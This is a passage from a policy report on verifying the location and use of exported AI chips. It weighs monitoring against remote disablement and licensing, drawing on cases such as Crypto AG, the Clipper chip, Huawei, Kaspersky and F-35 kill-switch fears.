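In an ordinary ping test, the landmark server sees the chip's network address and the time of its reply, which together may identify the site even if the message's contents are private. Heritage's claim that no additional data leaves is fair about the contents but leaves out the address. The operator could hide the address behind a relay, but the added delay would make the location less precise.

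*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows how to hide a device's location in theory, and mentions export controls on GPUs as a possible use. The device encrypts its replies to the landmarks and sends dummy messages, timed so that it seems to be at every permitted point at once. It then proves that its real position is one of those points, without revealing anything else to the landmarks.

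With ordinary signals, a simpler version of the method works against a lone cheat, but without special hardware a group of cheats in different places can fake any position. The strongest version therefore sends quantum states, and even that is secure only if the amount of quantum entanglement the cheats share is limited. The privacy guarantee assumes that the verifiers follow the protocol, although they may study the replies afterwards. For AI chips, security would also depend on keeping each chip's key secret.

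### Enforcement with less evidence

A bare "pass" or "fail" gives investigators little information to start with. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, predicts that regulators will use location data to focus their inquiries and find missing chips. A "fail" from the site in Johor would mean that more than 50 chips were missing or out of date, but it would not include their serial numbers.

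One remedy is to reveal more only when something looks wrong. Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take after an ambiguous result, from requesting clarification to demanding more intrusive checks in a narrow area. After a "fail", the license could require the operator to hand over the failing chips' serial numbers, while the other chips' records stayed private.

The exporter could also check a random sample. With each verdict, the Malaysian agency would send a hash of every chip's record, which would stop it from changing the records later. BIS would then pick some of them and ask to see the signed reports. Cankaya and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one false record as

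1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *p* is the share of records that are false and *k* is the number sampled. If the operator had sold 100 of its 10,000 chips and the agency had recorded them as present, a sample of 300 would catch the lie 95% of the time. If the operator had sold only ten, one sample would catch it 26% of the time, but ten weekly samples would bring the chance back to 95%. Each week, BIS would see 3% of the records. This suits an exporter that mainly wants to break up large smuggling rings.

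Sampling would not find the one chip that the employee sold, because the agency honestly recorded it as silent. To catch small thefts, the rule would need a deadline for either returning each silent chip to service or showing the broken hardware. Meeting the deadline would reveal a few serial numbers a week, which seems a small loss of privacy.

### What exists and what it would cost

The parts needed to check location and firmware are much closer to use than those needed to prove facts about a workload.

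| Design or component | Status |
|---|---|
| Attestation of identity and firmware | In commercial use |
| Ping timing with attested chips | Engineers have built a rudimentary H100 prototype; NVIDIA has announced its own version |
| Confidential computing on code that both sides have inspected | Hardware on sale; OpenMined and its partners have demonstrated the method |
| Host-run verifier for export reports | A proposal that could use existing parts |
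| Workload attestation reliable enough for regulators | Needs research and development |
| Gateway that shows the operator every bit sent | Design on paper |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Concept |
| Zero-knowledge proof of location | Theory |
| Shavit's check on training | Design with unsolved problems, including how to detect a faked transcript |

The rating for workload attestation comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which identifies NVIDIA's H100 as the most relevant existing platform. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexible guarantees "conceptual" and discusses what they could do "if realized". The technology could arrive in stages, because *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers versions from basic auditing to automated checks.

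Checking location would be cheap. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million. Adding a cryptographic proof for 10,000 chips would mean checking 10,000 signatures inside a zero-knowledge calculation once a week. That should be manageable because the proof would not cover customers' computations.

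Proving facts about the computations would take far more resources. Shavit rejected purely cryptographic proofs for large training runs because they slowed the work too much, and warned that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but their estimate excludes the storage operators would need.

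*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a sealed device beside the chip would take one to two years to develop, then a year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. If work began in January 2027, the devices could be ready between early 2029 and early 2030. That would be too late for the Chip Security Act's first requirement, but possibly in time for the stronger mechanisms that Commerce could require by the end of 2030.

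## Whether states object to being watched or to being switched off

A proof that hides a data center's workloads does not stop a foreign government from shutting the data center down. An exporter could know only a chip's serial number and still control a permission the chip needs to run. China's inquiry into the H20 raised tracking and remote shutdown together, so it does not show which worried Beijing more. Disputes over email, fighter jets and buses separate the two concerns better, although none involved AI chips.

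### Reports, commands and licenses

Observation means obtaining information about a chip without gaining any power to change what it does. Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip from afar, or withholding a permission it needs to run. Engineers can build it as a kill switch or an operating license. A kill switch stops the chip when a command arrives, so an operator can block it by disconnecting the machine from outside networks. An operating license stops the chip when a renewal fails to arrive, so disconnecting the machine does not prevent the shutdown.

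A chip can report to an exporter without the exporter being able to control it or switch it off. For attestation, the verifier only has to send the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that a chip with software that locates it by timing pings would keep computing as before even if someone moved it. Chinascope, a website that follows Chinese affairs, reports that NVIDIA says the servers behind its location software cannot write data back to the chips.

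Licensing can work with almost no reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses as cryptographic keys that act as temporary passwords. Each key unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets another key.

Representative Foster has instead outlined a license that expires. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a 2025 talk to AI safety researchers, he suggested renewing it every six months. Each time the chip starts up, it would check the license against a trusted timer in its own module and would not finish starting if the license had expired. The check needs no outside connection, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the license could arrive on physical media.

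The kind of limit affects how much the issuer learns. Renewing a six-month license shows little more than that the operator still wants to use the chip. Renewing a license for a set amount of computing also shows how heavily the chip has been used. Suppose a license covers 10²² operations and the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second when fully busy. A chip in constant use would need a new license after about 116 days, and one in use half the time would need one after about 231 days. The issuer could therefore estimate utilization from the renewal dates, without any telemetry.

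### How the harms differ

Being watched harms a host state slowly, and the state may never notice. An American negotiator could study Malaysia's chip utilization figures before a trade meeting without anyone in Johor knowing. The loss of secrecy is also permanent, because a state cannot make another government forget what it has learned.

A shutdown is immediately visible and, in principle, reversible. At the late-2026 rent of $7.19 per chip per hour, a site with 10,000 B300s would lose about $1.7 million in income for each idle day, and its customers might lose more. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if hospitals or critical infrastructure relied on the chips and had no proper backup. Whoever can disable the chips can also benefit without doing so, since a government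 that knows its licenses expire in March may make concessions in February.

The design determines how suddenly the host loses its chips. If the issuer stopped renewing six-month licenses at a site with 10,000 chips, and the expiry dates were spread evenly, about 55 licenses would lapse each day. The host would have weeks to negotiate while most of the site still worked. Under Foster's design, a running chip could continue past its expiry date until it restarted. If every license expired on the same day, a power cut the next morning could leave the whole site unable to restart.

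### Suppliers that cut service

In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his "disconnection", and that it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. Both accounts may be true, because Khan could have lost his email while the court kept its services, but neither makes clear who decided to disconnect him.

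Microsoft had promised in April 2025 to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. But in October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a package from a German government-owned company. The ICC chose a supplier outside the US government's reach rather than ask Microsoft for stronger privacy, though it is not a state and had more reason than most customers to expect further American sanctions.

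The Nayara Energy case involved different sanctions. Nayara runs a large oil refinery in India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and a few days later Microsoft suspended its email and other services. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted without notice and blocked access to Nayara's own data, even though Nayara had paid for its licenses. It sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services before the end of July, and Nayara withdrew the case. Microsoft said that it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

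India's foreign ministry had already said that the country did not recognize unilateral sanctions. Nayara still lost its email service because an American company chose to act on a European measure that had no legal force in India. A Malaysian data center could face the same problem with AI chips. Even if the data center trusted Washington, a chipmaker with business in many countries might stop service to satisfy another government.

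Khan and Nayara lost their services because their names were on sanctions lists. Neither cut-off required anyone to observe what the customer was doing, and a chip that reported nothing would have been just as vulnerable to being switched off.

### Suppliers that could cut service

Worries about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, grew in March 2025 after the United States paused military aid and intelligence-sharing with Ukraine. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defense company, told the newspaper Bild that an F-35 kill switch was "more than just a rumor". The Pentagon office that runs the program replied that no kill switch existed, and nobody has produced evidence of one. The more serious worry was that the United States could weaken allies' jets without a switch, by withholding the spare parts, software updates and data on enemy radars and missiles that they need.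 The jets could still take off but would become less capable over time.

Governments drew different conclusions. Portugal's defense minister cited the unpredictability of American policy when discussing whether to buy the F-35. Canada ordered a review of its planned purchase of 88. In Denmark, the chair of the parliament's defense committee publicly regretted the country's choice of the jet, yet in October 2025 the government decided to buy 16 more. Denmark presumably judged the aircraft worth the risk, and an operator might make the same judgment about a B200.

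Years earlier, F-35 buyers had objected to being watched. The jet's logistics system sent maintenance and other data to its maker, Lockheed Martin, in Texas. Norway's defense ministry said in 2017 that user countries needed a filter to hold back sensitive data, and in 2018 Lockheed received a contract to develop one. Revealing less helped answer the buyers' complaint, and they kept flying the jet. But a filter could not have addressed the worry in 2025 about spare parts and updates.

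The clearest case of a remote channel that could be used both to watch a machine and to switch it off also comes from Norway. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. It found that Yutong could reach the Chinese bus over the mobile network to update its software and run diagnostics, including on the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have stopped the bus or made it unusable. The Dutch bus did not receive updates over the air. Yutong could not drive its bus remotely, and Ruter found no sign that it had misused its access. Yutong said that it complied with local law and used the data to maintain and improve its vehicles.

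Ruter kept its Chinese buses. It announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and work on firewalls that would keep control of the buses local. It also said it wanted to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached a bus. Norway's transport minister said the government would assess the risks of buses from countries with which Norway had no security cooperation. These measures mostly addressed what could enter the vehicle. A data center could likewise inspect chip firmware updates before installing them, provided it could understand them and was free to reject them.

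In these few cases, the prospect of losing service seems to drive buyers away more than knowing that a supplier is watching. But the comparison is biased, because cut-offs are widely reported while most observation stays hidden. Observation can also end a contract once it is revealed. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, Germany's interior ministry decided to stop using the American company Verizon for government communications.

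### What the promise of no kill switch covers

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it separates monitoring chips from disabling them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the Act ensures that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

Supporters overstate the protection in Huizenga's June 2026 text when they say that the bill bans kill switches. Under the text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a kill switch. The Secretary of Commerce therefore has no duty to require one, but the clause does not prohibit it. A neighboring clause preserves the government's other powers under export law. The Secretary could also require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying methods of preventing unauthorized use, and a future official might argue that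 an operating license was one of them. A court could well reject that argument because of the kill-switch clause.

Congress has at least moved away from disabling chips since the bill first appeared. The original version, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), had no kill-switch clause, but it ordered a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy read as a route to kill switches. It also said that the Secretary "shall" require any extra mechanisms found appropriate. The 2026 text drops that part of the study, and Rehman notes that "shall" has become "may". The bill's prospects have improved too. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support on December 3 for a set of chip bills that committee lawmakers want in the annual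 defense package.

### If licensing follows reporting

Foster's plan for a bill requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs continues what he has said since 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. In his talk later that month, he said the bill would require proof of location but only order a study of licensing, and he called international talks over license conditions his "endgame". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) notes that some technology policy experts feared a tracking requirement could lead to more intrusive controls on the chip.

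Foster is one member of Congress and his plan is not US policy, but a host state deciding whether to accept reporting has to consider how easily a later US government could add licensing to chips already in the country. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add offline licensing within a year to chips that have common security features. It says a firmware-only version would not be fully secure, though workarounds could be unreliable or very expensive.

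An operator could refuse such an update if reporting were voluntary, but refusing would be harder under a rule that chips must run approved firmware. NVIDIA publishes the list of approved values, so it could approve a new version that checks for a license and later drop the old one. The operator would then have to install the license check or fail attestation. Foster's design also needs rollback protection, which prevents a return to older firmware, so the operator could not undo the change. Reporting and disabling are separate functions in the chip, but requiring operators to prove that their firmware is up to date could turn a chip that only reports into one that needs a license to run.

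Huizenga's bill offers some protection here, because its enhanced mechanisms would apply only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so they wouldn't cover a chip that stays in its rack. Foster's bill might not have the same limit. An operator could also ask for a contract that lets it keep its original firmware and receive security fixes separately.

No government has yet accepted reporting from AI chips and then faced a demand for licensing, so we can only infer how that would affect trust. Host states have already watched NVIDIA make an optional monitoring service compulsory within a year. If chips that only had to report later needed permission to run, host states would have good reason to treat any later limit on American power over the chips as temporary. This second reversal would also hurt privacy-preserving designs, because even a proof that reveals only a pass or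 fail relies on approved firmware.

Foster thinks that sharing control of licensing could make it acceptable. He told his audience that scientists he knew in Europe and Asia mistrusted the US government more than he would ever have believed. He proposes splitting the key that issues licenses among, for example, six countries, so that any four could issue a license. The United States could not then block a license alone, though any three countries together could. He would give the shares to the countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Malaysia might find such a group less alarming than the United States alone, but it would still need foreign permission to run its data centers.

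### Whether watching leads to punishment anyway

One could argue that this separates the two objections too neatly. An exporter that dislikes what a chip reports can withhold the next shipment, an update or a repair, so a state that accepts observation has accepted coercion too. Foster makes part of this connection. He values six-month licenses partly because they would give the authorities a "touchpoint" for dealing with an owner that stopped reporting how it used its chips.

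Microsoft's dealings with Israel show how usage records can lead a provider to cut off services. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's content. It found evidence about the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which is roughly the kind of information that telemetry provides. In September, it disabled some services to a unit of the ministry. But journalists, rather than usage figures, had prompted the review, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

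Most forms of pressure on a chip owner do not need reports from the chips at all:

| What the exporter or chipmaker withholds | Does it need reports from the chips? | Effect on chips already installed |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | No | None, but the site stops growing |
| Repairs and replacements | No | A gradual loss as chips fail |
| Firmware and software updates | No | They keep running, with known flaws unfixed |
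| Valid certificates for attestation | No, because NVIDIA issued the certificates | Confidential computing may stop; ordinary work continues |
| Renewal of an operating license | Only enough to identify the chip | They stop when the license expires or at the next restart |

The reported halt in server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026 is an example of the first row. It affected operators that no one had accused of wrongdoing, and it came before NVIDIA made reporting compulsory.

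Withholding repairs is also a much weaker threat than disablement, because a lapsed license could disable every chip at a site at once. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45% a year, a site with 10,000 chips that received no replacements would still have about 9,780 working after five years. If failures were twenty times as common, it would have about 6,240. The chips would be old by then, but the host would have had years to find another supplier.

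The certificates, which already exist, are a less obvious danger. If NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate, a customer whose software requires a valid one would not send the chip any data, even though the chip still worked. A bank that rents in confidential-computing mode could lose its service this way. A host state that wants reporting without coercion would therefore need some say over revocation, such as a notice period or a right of appeal.

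Reports can also help the exporter target punishment more narrowly. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that location checks would separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those that deserved investigation. An honest operator in Johor could therefore be better off if its chips reported their location, provided that the exporter exempted operators whose chips passed.

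## Whether openness has made foreign technology trusted

An operator who suspects that a foreign product has hidden functions can ask to inspect it. NVIDIA has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent partly to allow this, and Norway's Ruter wants to inspect updates before they reach its Chinese buses. Four earlier cases show how much the ability to inspect a product reassured buyers who distrusted the state behind it. In two of them, the US government sought access to encrypted messages, secretly through the Swiss company Crypto AG and openly through the Clipper chip. The other two concern Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, and Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, which both let foreign reviewers read their source code.

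### Machines built to pass inspection

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect the messages of diplomats, soldiers and spies. Miller (2020) revealed in *The intelligence coup of the century* that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly owned the company. They bought it in 1970 for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their names behind shell companies. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA became the sole owner in June 1994. The agency sold off the company's assets in 2018.

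The machines' weakness was in the encryption itself, not in a crude back door. Secure encryption depends on a stream of characters that looks random to anyone without the key. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, realized that an electronic circuit could appear to produce such a stream while repeating itself often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. The agency then designed the inner workings of the H-460, which Crypto AG released in 1967. The company sold secure models to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The rigging sometimes cut the time to break a message from months to seconds.

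The owners expected buyers to test the machines, so they required flaws that the usual statistical tests would miss and that could pass for human error if found. Testing the output would therefore have reassured a buyer. But two of the company's own engineers, who could study the design, worked out that they could break one model by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message.

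Suspicious customers usually lacked that access. In 1982, Argentina became convinced that its Crypto AG machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who secretly worked with the intelligence agencies. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and said that the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, but resumed buying almost immediately afterward. Press reports in the mid-1990s led at least six countries to cancel or suspend contracts. The Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines because they suspected the company's ties to the West, and that suspicion protected them better than Widman's technical explanation protected Argentina.

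Miller relied heavily on the CIA's internal history, which was written by people with reason to celebrate the operation. But *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), confirmed that the history was genuine, though it contained errors about Switzerland. The report also established that Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that the company exported weak devices and that foreign services owned it. Swiss intelligence then used the weaknesses itself, later with American consent. No Swiss defense minister learned of this until 2019.

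The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss government. Swiss officials could check the devices they bought and sometimes influence the design. The committee thinks this is possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland, and it concluded that buying encryption from foreign suppliers would be irresponsible.

Even domestic production did not by itself guarantee secure equipment. Another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies before officials discovered the problem and fixed it. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) notes that the Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified the manufacturer as Omnisec. Inspection worked for Switzerland when its experts knew how to break codes and could press the manufacturer for changes, but Malaysia has no comparable influence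 over the design of a B200.

### A back door announced in advance

The US government was open about its purpose when it proposed the Clipper chip, which NVIDIA now cites as a warning against built-in controls. The chip, announced in April 1993, would encrypt calls and data while giving investigators a way to read them. Export law was the lever. Companies could freely export products containing the chip, but strong encryption without government access required an arms-control license that they were unlikely to get. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how the system worked:

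1. The chip encrypted each call with a temporary key, using Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed.
2. It also sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the temporary key and a 16-bit checksum, a number for detecting false blocks.
3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the block passed this check.
4. Investigators who intercepted the call could read the serial number and ask two agencies for their shares of that chip's permanent key. Together, the shares unlocked the temporary key.

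The government invited five outside experts to examine Skipjack. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher through a shortcut, or by trying every key within the next 30 to 40 years. The experts lacked time for a full evaluation, so they mostly reviewed the NSA's design and testing process and added some tests of their own. They left the rest of the system for a later report. Foreign nationals could not see the cipher's design, so a buyer in Germany would have had to trust the experts' findings.

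In 1994, Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a card that the NSA had given him and found a flaw in a part of the system that the experts had left for later. The block of data that carried the investigators' copy of the key was protected by a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, but investigators would receive a useless copy of the key. Blaze found this without seeing the secret cipher, because he could send data to a working device and watch how it responded.

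His discovery weakened the government's access rather than the user's privacy. Chips that report to an exporter could have the same problem, because a host state that examined the mechanism closely enough to rule out hidden functions might also learn how to fake a report. GPDel similarly observes that, with encryption, the ability to check a device is inseparable from the ability to exploit its weaknesses. An exporter therefore has a security reason to limit inspection, even if it has nothing to hide.

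NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied to Blaze that the technology still met its basic design objective and that private use was strictly voluntary. Few people chose to use it. AT&T, the only company to make a full product with the chip, sold a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* describes the government as the only major customer and says that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

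Blaze argues that buyers would have rejected Clipper even without the flaw he found, because it required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up and relaxed its export rules. The case is weak evidence of how much buyers disliked the access itself, but it shows that disclosing the access did not make them accept it when they could get encryption without it. Companies that want to train large AI models have fewer alternatives to NVIDIA than those buyers had to Clipper.

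### Huawei's code in a British laboratory

Britain's inspection was the most thorough of the four. In 2010, Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the center and employed its roughly 40 staff, who held British security clearances. They could examine the company's source code and hardware and report flaws to the telephone companies that used its equipment. From 2014, an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published yearly assessments of the center's work.

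The board's 2019 report was scathing about Huawei's engineering. Software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, along with 304 partial copies of 14 versions. A flaw in a library has to be fixed in every copy, and engineers can easily miss one among hundreds. The board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term security risks. But British cybersecurity officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

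The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the equipment in use ran the code they had read. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that a machine runs. To check a telephone company's equipment, inspectors compile the source themselves and compare the result with the installed file. This works only with a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce an identical file. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that in 2018 the board said there was no complete trail from the reviewed source to the software in British networks. Even if inspectors found the source harmless, the networks could have been running different code.

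Better builds would have solved that problem, but the center could not test for two other risks. A Chinese law passed in 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and reading code cannot show what a company will do when ordered to comply. The center also could not examine equipment that Huawei had not yet designed.

Even so, Britain did not expel Huawei when the board criticized its code. In January 2020, the government decided to keep the company out of the most sensitive parts of the country's networks and to cap its share of the rest at 35%. In May, the US Commerce Department restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components and that officials could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July, the government banned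 purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered the removal of existing 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

Politics also influenced the decision. The United States had pressed Britain for a ban, and 38 members of the governing Conservative Party had rebelled over Huawei in March. This pressure is hard to separate from the technical argument, because the American restrictions both created the technical problem and gave Britain a convenient reason to change course. The timing suggests that inspection let Britain tolerate Huawei for a decade, but only while the supply of parts was stable and the United States accepted the arrangement, neither of which the laboratory controlled.

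Other European countries have restricted Huawei without building a laboratory like the one in Banbury:

| Country | Main restriction on Huawei in 5G networks |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Regulators banned new equipment in 2020 and required removal of existing equipment by January 2025 |
| France | Authorities told operators in 2020 that they would not renew expiring permits, which implies a phase-out by about 2028 |
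| Germany | Operators agreed in 2024 to remove Huawei from core networks by the end of 2026, and to replace its management software in the rest by the end of 2029 |
| Britain | Operators must remove it by the end of 2027 |

The restrictions remain uneven. The European Commission said in June 2023 that ten of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. In 2025, Spain was still using Huawei equipment to store court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a law that would require high-risk suppliers' equipment to be removed from mobile networks across the EU, generally within three years of the supplier being listed as high-risk. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments.

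The EU's existing guidance, agreed in January 2020, asks governments to consider how likely a foreign state is to interfere with a supplier. Huawei had opened a center in Brussels the year before where customers could test its products and examine source code, but a clean review there could not show how likely China was to interfere with the company. European governments could also buy from the European suppliers Ericsson and Nokia, so excluding Huawei did not mean going without 5G. Britain estimated that its 2020 decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay its 5G network by two to three years.

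### Kaspersky's move to Switzerland

Kaspersky went further than Huawei in letting outsiders check that its source code matched its products. In September 2017, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, citing the risk that Russia could exploit it. The company announced a transparency program the following month. It opened a center in Zurich in 2018 and had about a dozen worldwide by 2024. Visitors from governments and corporate customers could read source code, past updates and the rules for detecting malicious files. They could also compile the source and compare the result with the software Kaspersky distributed.

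Kaspersky also moved customer data to Zurich. In November 2018, it began processing suspicious files from European users there, and it later did the same for users in the United States and Canada. This reduced the amount of data stored in Russia, but the company kept its headquarters and many of its developers in Moscow, so people who could write an update or receive an order from the Russian government were still there.

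Antivirus software is especially hard to prove safe by inspection. It needs wide access to a computer to find malicious files, and it receives frequent updates to recognize new ones. If reviewers take four weeks to study a version and the company releases an update every day, customers will have installed 28 unreviewed updates by the time the review ends. Reviewers could examine those later, but an attacker could do harm before then with a single malicious update sent to a few chosen computers.

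In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised users to replace Kaspersky's products. It warned that the Russian government could force the company to carry out an attack, or use the company in one without its knowledge. The agency did not accuse Kaspersky of wrongdoing or base its warning on a flaw in the code.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar conclusion in June 2024, when it banned Kaspersky's sales to Americans from July 20 and its updates from September 29. BIS cited Russia's legal power over the company, the software's privileged access to customers' computers, and Kaspersky's ability to install malicious code or withhold updates. Kaspersky had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, but BIS decided that only a ban would remove the risk. The company complained that BIS had acted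 on theoretical concerns and the political climate rather than a full evaluation of its products.

Both descriptions are fair. BIS was judging what Kaspersky could do in the future, and examining its past code could not settle that. Shortly before the update ban took effect, Kaspersky's software on many American computers deleted itself and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but many said they had not expected an automatic replacement. Nothing suggests anyone meant harm, and Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection. But a company in Moscow had used an ordinary update to replace a program on its customers' machines, which is the power that worried BIS.

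### How AI chips differ

The four cases are an imperfect guide to chips that report to an exporter. Crypto AG deceived its customers, who believed that nobody else could read their messages. NVIDIA has already disclosed what Fleet Intelligence collects, so exposing it can't produce the same sense of betrayal. A buyer can also refuse, negotiate a narrower report or keep sensitive work on other machines. Argentina had no reason to do any of this until it suspected a problem.

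An operator can read the source code of the agent that collects the reports, but NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the firmware inside its GPUs, so the operator has to trust the company about the firmware. Even a GPU that passes attestation could have a flaw like the ones in Crypto AG's machines, because the flaw could be in the firmware NVIDIA has approved.

Attestation could, however, let reviewers confirm that deployed chips run the code they inspected, which the inspectors in Banbury could not do. Suppose NVIDIA let Malaysian experts read and compile the firmware's source code, and the result had the same hash as the approved version. A verifier run by the host could then check every day that each chip was running the reviewed code. The experts would still need to trust the silicon, and they would have to repeat the review for each update. If an export rule made new firmware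 compulsory before they had finished, the review would offer little protection.

Updates also make a promise of openness hard to keep. A contract could let operators receive security fixes separately and also require NVIDIA to notify host governments of new reporting functions. This notice would be more useful than a single review of the source code, since the main fear is what the exporter may demand later.

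Supply is a separate problem, because Malaysia could not learn from any code review whether it would be able to buy replacements in three years. Britain's inspectors lost confidence in Huawei partly because a third country cut off the company's supply of components, and NVIDIA also depends on foreign factories and suppliers.

American allies may give NVIDIA the benefit of the doubt that they denied Huawei. The decisions on Huawei and Kaspersky concern Chinese and Russian suppliers, so they are weak evidence of how Germany or Japan would treat an American one. Crypto AG offers more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Britain, Sweden, Israel and Switzerland knew of the operation or received intelligence from it, and none of them exposed it, though they had reason to value the information it gave them. Its targets also included Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, whose membership in NATO did not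 protect them.

The records that Miller obtained identify at least 62 Crypto AG customers, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, four of the five countries now subject to the November licensing rule. The fifth, Singapore, does not appear, but the list is incomplete. The records do not show which model each customer received, and officials in these countries have not publicly linked the old machines to NVIDIA's reports. Still, a skeptical adviser in Jakarta could cite Crypto AG as a real example of American intelligence using a trusted supplier.

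The same adviser could apply BIS's reasoning about Kaspersky to Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA is subject to American law, operators install its agent with administrator rights, and the company can issue or withhold updates. The agent collects far less than antivirus software does, and NVIDIA has no record of using it against customers, but BIS banned Kaspersky without requiring proof of misuse. BIS also relied on the US government's classification of Russia as a "foreign adversary". Malaysia does not classify the United States that way, and its choice about NVIDIA may depend more on whether that changes than on what its engineers find in the code.

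## Whether the law lets attestation data leave the country

Local law may forbid an operator from sending a report abroad, even if the operator is willing. Data localization is a legal duty to keep data in a country or to get approval before sending it abroad. Whether it applies to a chip's report depends on the data field, the country and the recipient. Suppose a neocloud rents a chip to the bank in Jakarta and records the chip's serial number, site, firmware version and utilization, along with the time and the bank's name. The data center could be in Frankfurt, Shanghai, Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, and the operator could send the record to either NVIDIA or BIS. No regulator or court in these places is known to have ruled on reports from AI chips, so the answers below apply general rules to a new case.

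### When a chip's record is about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so the bank's name is not personal data. Neither is the serial number of a chip that one company owns and another rents.

That changes if the customer is a self-employed researcher in Berlin. The researcher's name is personal data, and the other fields can become personal data if someone can link them to the researcher. Hourly utilization, for example, would show when the researcher works. In a 2023 case involving the truck maker Scania, the EU's Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number, which is a close parallel to a chip's serial number, is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person.

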